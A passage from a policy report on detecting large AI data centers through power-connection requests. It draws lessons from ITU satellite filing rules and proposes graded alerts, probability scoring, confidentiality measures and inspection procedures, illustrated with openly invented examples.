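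In 1999 the ITU's council instead agreed to charge for processing filings submitted after November 7, 1998. Members insisted that the fee should only recover costs, not deter paper satellites, because they considered it their sovereign right to decide how many filings they needed. Each state also received one free filing a year.

The average invoice rose from about $1,100 in 2000 to $13,000 in 2002 and $31,000 in 2003. Filings fell even though the 2003 figure was about 0.01% of the cost of a typical satellite. *ITU Satellite Filing Fees* (Oberst, 2003) reports a "marked reduction" in coordination requests in 2002 and a fall in the ITU's processing delay from 154 weeks to 129. By March 2003, states had withdrawn 98 requests, more than three times as many as in all of 2002.

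This is stronger evidence than there is for the due-diligence rule, particularly because the drop came when the bills became large. Sung says that new staff and automation also helped to reduce the backlog, but those wouldn't explain why states withdrew requests, whereas a slowing world economy might. Two decades later, Falle, Wright and colleagues concluded in *One million (paper) satellites* that the fees partly curbed speculative filings for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator.

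States and operators found ways to pay less. Some probably rushed to apply before the fees began. The fixed part of the fee covered filings up to a certain complexity, so operators designed theirs to stay under that limit. States also had a reason to use their free filing for their most complicated satellite. Others didn't pay, and by 2004, 19 countries owed the ITU about $7.8 million on 152 overdue invoices. An operator whose state didn't pay could lose its place, since the ITU had begun to cancel unpaid filings under rules that applied from August 2003.

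### Deadlines for launching

The seven-year deadline requires a real satellite, which is much harder to fake than a form, but an operator can meet it with a satellite that has little other purpose. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) describes how Tonga's satellite company bought an old spacecraft, renamed it Esiafi-1 and moved it to 70° east, one of nine positions the country had sought. The company planned to sell telephone and data services, though a skeptic could argue from the satellite's age that it was a placeholder.

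The deadline was weaker still for constellations, groups of satellites that work together, often thousands of them in low orbits. Zhang (2022) explains in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* that a single satellite was enough to bring a whole constellation into use. In 2015, the head of the ITU's radio bureau warned that this could lead to a "resurgence" of paper satellites.

In 2019 ITU members added three later deadlines, called milestones, for constellations in certain frequency bands. The table shows these deadlines for a constellation of 96,714 satellites that China filed in December 2025, assuming the rule covers its frequencies.

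| Years after filing | Minimum in orbit | Satellites required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One satellite | 1 | December 2032 |
| 9 | 10% | 9,672 | December 2034 |
| 12 | 50% | 48,357 | December 2037 |
| 14 | 100% | 96,714 | December 2039 |

The ITU requires states to report what they have deployed within 30 days of each deadline. According to Main Engine Cut Off's *ITU Updates Megaconstellations Milestones* (2019), an operator that falls short keeps rights in proportion to the number of satellites it has launched. An operator therefore risks little by filing for more satellites than it launches.

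The milestones don't seem to have discouraged large filings. Falle and colleagues found that states filed for over a million satellites, in more than 300 constellations, between 2017 and 2022. States filed for more than 900,000 of these satellites after adopting the milestones. The total was over 115 times the number of working satellites in orbit, and the largest filing, from Rwanda, was for 337,320 satellites. It is too early to judge how many filings the milestones will remove, since a constellation filed just after the 2019 conference won't reach its 10% deadline until late 2028.

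In December 2025, China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in about 14 constellations (Cheng and Ma, 2026, *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*). Most belonged to two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. *China applies to put 200,000 satellites in space* (Coordinates, 2026) reports that the institute behind both was registered the day after it submitted the filings. The institute would have to launch more than 19,000 satellites by the end of 2034 to meet the first milestone for the two constellations. *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (Forrester, 2026) puts the number of Chinese-made satellites now in orbit at 1,300 to 1,900.

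Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues from the scale alone that China can't be planning to launch all the satellites in the near term. That is very likely right, but China may still launch some of them. Others have also made huge requests. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026) reports that companies have proposed more than 1.7 million satellites to the US communications regulator, about a million of them from SpaceX.

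The ITU has enforced at least some of its launch deadlines. In July 2026 it refused the satellite company Globalstar an extension for a fleet licensed by France, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026).

### Who files for whom

A company can choose which state files for it, and states differ in their fees and in how closely they examine a plan. Falle and colleagues found that Norway, Germany and the United States had filed on behalf of SpaceX, while the United Kingdom, France and Mexico had filed on behalf of its competitor OneWeb. De Selding reports in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network* that SpaceX also filed for 29,988 satellites through Tonga in October 2023.

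Companies also split one constellation across several filings. The second generation of SpaceX's Starlink appeared in about 22. The ITU has found that operators sometimes do this because each part can meet an interference limit that the whole constellation would exceed. Someone counting filings would count this constellation about 22 times, and someone counting by country could miss that one company was behind filings from several states. Falle and colleagues had to remove repeated filings before estimating the number of satellites.

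### How far the comparison holds for data centers

A satellite filing is much more like a power request than like a notice about an AI data center, because operators file for satellites to get protected frequencies and developers file power requests to get electricity. A notice to an AI authority might bring the developer only questions and inspections. Developers would then have little reason to file too many notices and good reason to file late, describe the project vaguely or not file at all.

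The ITU's penalties would therefore work badly for such notices. A satellite operator loses its place in line when the ITU cancels its filing, but a data center developer might be glad to have its notice canceled. A fee for each notice would give developers another reason not to file. Cancellation and fees could work if developers needed the notice to get something valuable, such as a grid connection, but they might then file speculative notices too.

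The ITU's experience is much less useful for finding projects that nobody reports. In 1997 its committee knew of relatively few satellites that had started operating without any attempt at coordination and had caused complaints of harmful interference. Satellite operators have a strong reason to take part because they want protection from interference themselves, whereas an AI developer would lose no such protection by not reporting a project.

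The committee warned that monitoring couldn't always prove that a network didn't exist, even though outsiders can track a satellite and often pick up its signals. Under the rules of the time, the ITU also couldn't use monitoring data to delete an entry unless the state agreed. An authority with satellite images of an empty field would have the same difficulty if only the developer or its government could correct the record.

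Choosing a convenient filing state should be less of a problem for data centers than for satellites. A satellite can operate under almost any country's filing, whereas the natural government to report a data center is the one on whose land it stands. But states would probably still insist on their sovereignty, and those that refused to let the ITU judge how many satellites they needed may also refuse to let an international body check their data center plans. A national authority dealing with companies could demand evidence more freely.

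False entries also do less harm in a register of data centers than in one of satellites. Other satellite operators must plan around a paper satellite, whereas an abandoned data center notice mainly wastes the authority's time. The authority could therefore keep doubtful notices on file, as long as it didn't treat them all as equally likely to result in a data center.

Unchecked contract details would weaken data center notices too, because the problem doesn't depend on why someone files. An authority that marked an announced 1,000 MW campus as built when its first 50 MW building opened would repeat the ITU's mistake of accepting one satellite for a constellation of thousands.

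## How could a notification regime use unreliable requests?

An authority with access to power requests could send an alert about every request, or only about those that pass some test. It could also keep all the requests in a confidential file and issue graded alerts, which state how likely each project is. Graded alerts would probably handle duplicates and doubtful projects best, but they would take the most work. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include nothing like them, so the graded design below is a suggestion, except for features credited to a named rule or proposal.

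### Alerts about every request

Sending an alert about every request gives the longest warning and misses only projects that never file. In Texas, this policy would have produced 688 alerts about large projects by July 2026. Recipients could easily mistake that total for a forecast. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026), a study of grid operations, warns against reading the Texas queue as a forecast and bases its own test case on publicly announced projects instead.

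The alerts would also go out of date quickly. Utility Dive's *Georgia Power's Large Load Pipeline Shrinks By 6 GW* (2025) reports that 14.3 GW left the utility's pipeline, its list of possible new customers, over three months, while new projects added 6.8 GW and existing ones grew by 1.6 GW. The departures equaled about a quarter of the pipeline's starting total. If an authority sent one alert per request and never followed up, other governments would soon be monitoring sites where nothing was being built.

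Utilities would find this design easy, because they already have the list of requests. The recipients would have to separate the real requests from the speculative and duplicate ones. They would also see where every developer was looking for power, which makes this the worst design for keeping developers' plans secret.

### Alerts only about requests that pass a test

One US proposal shows how a test might work, although it does not start from power requests. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department proposed that companies report each quarter any very large computing cluster they planned to acquire or develop within six months. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 100 MW. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

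A company that expects to have a cluster within six months has probably ordered the chips, so this rule would have caused few false alarms. But quarterly reports that cover the next six months give only three to six months of warning. The company might have requested power three years before the report.

The other proposal would give notice much earlier. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Representative McIver, would make developers publicly announce an AI data center at least 180 days before a "definitive step." Such steps include signing a power contract, starting work on the land and placing equipment orders that the developer can't cancel. Signing an option on land designated for an AI data center also counts, and options are cheap. A developer that took options on four sites to build one data center would have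 to make four public announcements, three of them for data centers it wouldn't build. It would also have to reveal each site six months before securing it, which would give the landowner time to raise the price.

The bill requires companies that work on the same data center to make a single joint disclosure, which would prevent some double counting. It doesn't require them to announce a cancellation or a change in size.

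A test strict enough to screen out speculative projects tends to come late. An authority that discards the requests that fail also has no file to reopen if a buyer later takes over the project, as happened at the Cloverleaf site.

### Graded alerts

In the earlier invented queue of 1,000 requests, where applicants could show up to two pieces of evidence, an authority that kept every request on file could sort them into three groups:

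| Evidence | Requests | Real projects | Chance that each is real | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces | 117 | 81 | 69% | Inspect, or alert other governments |
| One piece | 306 | 18 | 6% | Question the developer, check satellite images |
| Neither | 577 | 1 | 0.2% | Keep on file |

A filter that required both pieces of evidence would miss 19 of the 100 real projects. The graded design uses the same evidence, so it is no better at telling real projects from others. But it lets the authority give the middle group a brief check, so that 99 of the real projects get at least some attention.

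| | Every request | Requests that pass a test | Graded alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Very low | High if the test is strict | Varies, but each alert states its chance |
| Missed projects | Those that never file | Also those that fail the test | Those that never file, and a few at the lowest grade |
| Lead time | Longest | Short if the test is strict | Long for doubtful alerts, shorter for firm ones |
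| Burden | Falls on the recipients | Lightest | Falls mainly on the authority |
| Secrecy | Recipients see the whole queue | Recipients see advanced projects | The authority sees everything, others see what the grade allows |

### One record for each project

*Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) describes double counting as an underappreciated reason why forecasts of data center demand are unstable. Once the authority has matched requests for the same project, it should therefore keep them in a single record.

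A record would name the parent company and any known end-use customer, and give the likely size, expected energization date and every candidate site. It would also state the chance that the project goes ahead by that date, and the chance for each site. Staff would note the evidence behind each figure, when it arrived, and whether it came from the developer, the utility or an independent source. If a contract later turned out to be false, staff could see which estimates depended on it.

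The authority might sort projects into three grades by their chance of going ahead. It would keep a project with less than a 25% chance on file without telling anyone else. Between 25% and 75%, it would issue a "watch" alert giving the project's size and the possible states or provinces. Above 75%, it would issue a "probable" alert naming the likely site. These boundaries are arbitrary, and a real authority would set them by comparing the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed project.

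**Updates.** Developers would have 30 days to report a sale, a withdrawal, a new customer or a change in size of 20% or more. The authority should measure the change from the last size reported. Otherwise a developer could shrink a project from 500 MW to 410 MW and then to 340 MW without reporting either cut. After a sale, the buyer would take over the duty to report.

Silence is hard to interpret unless developers must report that nothing has changed. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have required a company that had filed one notice to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

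At least one utility can give regular updates on its projects by stage. Georgia Power's *Q1 2026 Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) is one of the quarterly reports that the state regulator requires. At the end of March 2026, the company had 31 large projects with commitments, of which ten were online, 11 had broken ground and ten had not started construction (Georgia Power, 2026). It was tracking these few firm projects within a very large and uncertain pipeline that totaled 76.2 GW.

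To stay in Georgia Power's long-term pipeline, large customers must show financial commitments and readiness. A developer that doesn't could lose its chance of getting power. An AI authority has no power supply to withhold, so it would gain nothing by deleting the record of an expired request. The record should drop to a lower grade but stay on file, and the developer should still have to report any new activity.

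The authority could calculate how much a lack of progress should lower the probability that a project is real. Suppose 80% of real projects at a certain stage make visible progress within a year, compared with 20% of the others. A year without visible progress then multiplies the odds that the project is real by 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4. A 40% probability would fall to 14% after one such year and 4% after two. Staff would have to judge progress against the project's own schedule.

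### One project with four requests

Larkfield is an invented developer that wants to build one 400 MW data center. In March 2027 it files four power requests through four subsidiaries, in Ohio, Indiana, Georgia and Texas.

| Date | What the authority learns | Chance the project goes ahead | Chance for each site | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Four companies have each asked for 400 MW | Four separate records | 5% each | None |
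| June 2027 | Larkfield owns all four and wants one site | 20% | 5% each | None |
| February 2028 | A cloud company has agreed to rent whichever site gets power first | 60% | 15% each | Watch: 400 MW in one of four states |
| August 2028 | Larkfield has withdrawn the Ohio request | 60% | 20% each for three sites | Ohio removed |
| November 2028 | Larkfield has sold the Indiana site | 60% | 30% each for Georgia and Texas | Indiana removed |
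| March 2029 | Larkfield has signed a 300 MW power contract in Georgia and ordered transformers | 80% | Georgia 72%, Texas 8% | Probable: 300 MW at the Georgia site |
| January 2030 | Satellite images show foundations in Georgia | 95% | Georgia 94%, Texas 1% | Updated |
| March 2031 | The Georgia site has power | Built | Georgia | Closed as correct |

If rental agreements are six times as common among projects that go ahead as among those that don't, finding one raises the odds that a project will go ahead from 1/4 to 3/2, which is a rise in probability from 20% to 60%.

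Larkfield's withdrawal in Ohio doesn't lower the project's chance of being built, because Larkfield has given up a site and not the data center. Staff who kept four separate records would have counted the withdrawal as a failed project. The sale in Indiana requires a new record, starting with a low probability and no customer, since the buyer may build a second data center there.

If the authority had issued an alert for every request, other governments would have received four alerts in March 2027, four years before energization, and three would have been false. If it had waited for a power contract, it would have issued one correct alert 24 months ahead. Under the graded design, the first alert comes 37 months ahead and is correct as long as readers understand that it lists possible places.

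### Scoring the forecasts

Estimates of the probability that requested load will appear are useful only if someone checks them against outcomes. Georgia Power uses a Load Realization Model to predict how much of the proposed load will appear. Staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission compared the forecasts with outcomes and found that large projects were coming in below them. According to Utility Dive, the staff blamed cancellations, delays and lower success rates, and counted 33 data center projects totaling 11.3 GW that had left the pipeline since the company's 2023 plan update.

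A delayed project could make an alert wrong if the latest date is 2028 but correct if it is 2029. The authority should therefore write down in advance what would make an alert correct, including the place, the minimum size and the latest date.

One common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the data center opens as described and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three of ten projects succeed. A forecaster who gave each of them a 30% chance would score 0.21, and one who gave them all no chance would score 0.30. A third forecaster gave an 80% chance to four projects, including the three that succeeded, and 5% to the other six. That forecaster would score about 0.08.

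Staff also need to know whether their estimates tend to be too high or too low. If they gave each of 50 projects a 60% chance of opening and only 20 opened, their estimates were too high, and they should use something closer to 40% for similar projects in future. Before making that change, they should check whether a common cause, such as a transformer shortage or a state's pause on construction, stopped many of the projects at once.

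These scores cover only projects on file. To measure missed projects, staff could take every large data center that opens, including those that satellites or journalists find first, and look back for its earliest alert. They could also pick some low-grade records at random and investigate them thoroughly. The sample would have to be fairly large, because even if none of 60 records turned out to be real, the true share could still be as high as about 5%, or nearly 30 of the 577 projects in the lowest group above.

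Because it can take years to learn whether a data center gets built, the authority should also forecast earlier events, such as whether a developer will sign a power contract by December. It could then correct some mistakes within months. Accurate forecasts of contracts wouldn't guarantee accurate forecasts of finished buildings, but inaccurate ones would be an early sign that the building forecasts may be wrong too.

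### Commercial secrecy

Developers could object that a central file of all their plans might leak and would attract thieves. They would have an even stronger case against public announcements such as those in McIver's bill. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register would have kept companies' answers confidential under an existing law, unless the president decided that secrecy harmed national defense.

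Georgia's approach is a compromise between disclosure and confidentiality. Under an agreement with the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission, Georgia Power publishes a twice-yearly report on its large data center customers and a summary of each contract. It can keep some details secret, though it doesn't always succeed. The public cover letter to its *Quarterly Large Load Economic Development Report* (2026) blacks out the amount of power that customers committed to in April 2026, but a version of the report on the regulator's website gives it as 3,200 MW.

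An AI authority should expect similar slips. It could reduce the damage by storing company names separately from locations and by not collecting prices or technical designs that it doesn't need. Some risk would remain, and developers would be right to demand penalties for officials who leaked.

The regime may also benefit developers. Powell and colleagues suggest that publishing more about the grid and the queue could reduce the number of requests that developers file only to get information. The authority could publish regional totals with duplicates removed, which would show serious developers how much competition they face.

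Secrecy is harder to protect between rival governments. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require its technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Under a graded design, each country could instead keep its own file and share a project's location only when the project reached the highest grade. The other country would then have to trust that the file was complete or find ways to check it.

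### Administrative cost

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would require 5,000 hours of work a year from all the companies together. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, an average of at least 333 hours each. A file of power requests would include many more developers, but each record would need less information, and utilities already have most of it.

If each of the 688 large projects in Texas took the authority 20 hours a year, it would need 13,760 hours, or about eight full-time employees. Developers might spend a similar amount of time. The 20 hours are a guess, and a disputed case could take weeks. But even several times as much time would cost little compared with one large data center.

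Reporting would be harder for small applicants. A technology company could assign the reports to its lawyers, while a land broker with one site might have to hire someone. To limit the work, the authority could ask for only a short form until a project reached the "watch" grade. Matching would also help, since Larkfield's four requests would need only one set of updates.

### Asking before accusing

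Suppose a foreign satellite photographs digging at the Texas site that Larkfield gave up, but the file lists the data center's location as Georgia. The foreign government could publicly accuse the United States of hiding a second data center, or it could first ask about the digging.

Arms control treaties already provide for such questions. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, states should try to resolve doubts between themselves whenever possible, and a state has ten days to answer a question. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can go to the treaty's Executive Council, which can have experts examine the facts. The council must tell all members about the request, so only the first exchange is private.

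Scher and colleagues propose a faster process for AI, in which a state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The concern goes to that state and to the treaty's council and director-general at the same time. This speed makes sense for a suspected training run, which could end within weeks, but is unnecessary for a data center that won't open for three years. In most such cases, a private first round of 30 days would be enough, with the formal process to follow if doubts remained.

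The question should state how confident the questioner is. "We think there is a 40% chance that this is a data center of 200 MW or more" is easier to answer calmly than a claim that the other side has broken its word. The reply should include something the questioner can check. In the Texas case, the United States might name the new owner, say that it is building a warehouse, and invite a diplomat to visit. A small electrical connection would support the claim, because a warehouse needs far less power than a large data center. The foreign government could then lower its estimate without having made an accusation.

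If talks fail, both treaties allow a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The AI treaty would require its council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The AI treaty also limits each country to 20 such inspections a year. A regime with hundreds of doubtful projects would have to resolve nearly all of them by asking questions.

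### When a government creates the noise

Utilities' filters assume that applicants want power and don't want to waste money. A government that wants to mislead others may not care how large the deposit is, and if it owns the utility, it pays the deposit to itself. It can request power for data centers it never intends to build, or leave a real one out of the queue.

If a government files false requests, evidence that it can easily produce loses its value. Suppose 90% of real projects have a deposit, a deed and a permit, compared with 20% of the others. Having all three then multiplies the odds that a project is real by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. If the government provides the same papers for 90% of its false projects, the multiplier for telling those from real projects is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so having the papers doesn't change the odds.

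The false projects could also use up inspections. If a country listed 200 plausible sites and inspectors could visit 20 a year, they would have a 10% chance of reaching any particular site in the first year, unless they had better information about which sites to visit.

Scoring could make this problem worse. If only 2% of a country's listed projects ever opened, a simple forecasting formula would give its new projects a very low probability of opening, including a real and important one. The authority should treat a long list of abandoned plans as a reason to ask questions, and look for physical evidence before it dismisses the next filing.

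Some filters would still help, mainly those that require real resources or the cooperation of outsiders. A government has less control over a foreign manufacturer's delivery records than over a contract it can order its own ministry to sign. A decoy with a substation, cooling equipment and a high-voltage line also costs much more than a cleared field. At the roughly $11.5 million per megawatt planned for the Cloverleaf site, a complete 300 MW data center would cost about $3.5 billion. A government could build an empty shell for much less, so inspectors would need to look inside.

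Baker and colleagues propose a method borrowed from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would visit a site during construction and compare it with the declared design, so that the builder couldn't add hidden rooms for undeclared computers. They also propose using suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts to find sites that a government had not declared.

Finding projects omitted from the government's list requires a search that doesn't start from that list. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar countries from interfering with each other's satellites and other means of observation, and from deliberately hiding sites from them. It would also protect and offer asylum to people who reported undeclared data centers. For finding omitted projects, these rules would matter more than deposits, which only affect requests that someone files.

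Comparing a country's list of declared data centers with an independent list can give a rough estimate of how many sites are undeclared. Suppose a country declares 100 large data centers, and analysts using satellites independently find 40, of which 36 are on the country's list. The country's list seems to cover 90% of all sites, which suggests a total of about 111. But the calculation assumes that declared and undeclared sites are equally easy to find. A government that leaves a site off the list will probably hide it from satellites too, so the true number could be higher.

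Independent observation also has limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located data centers containing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large sites and using public sources. It could match 15.7 million chips to their owners, but knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden data centers only when an agreement began. That search would have to account for the chips already sold, including the hundreds of thousands to millions with no known owner.
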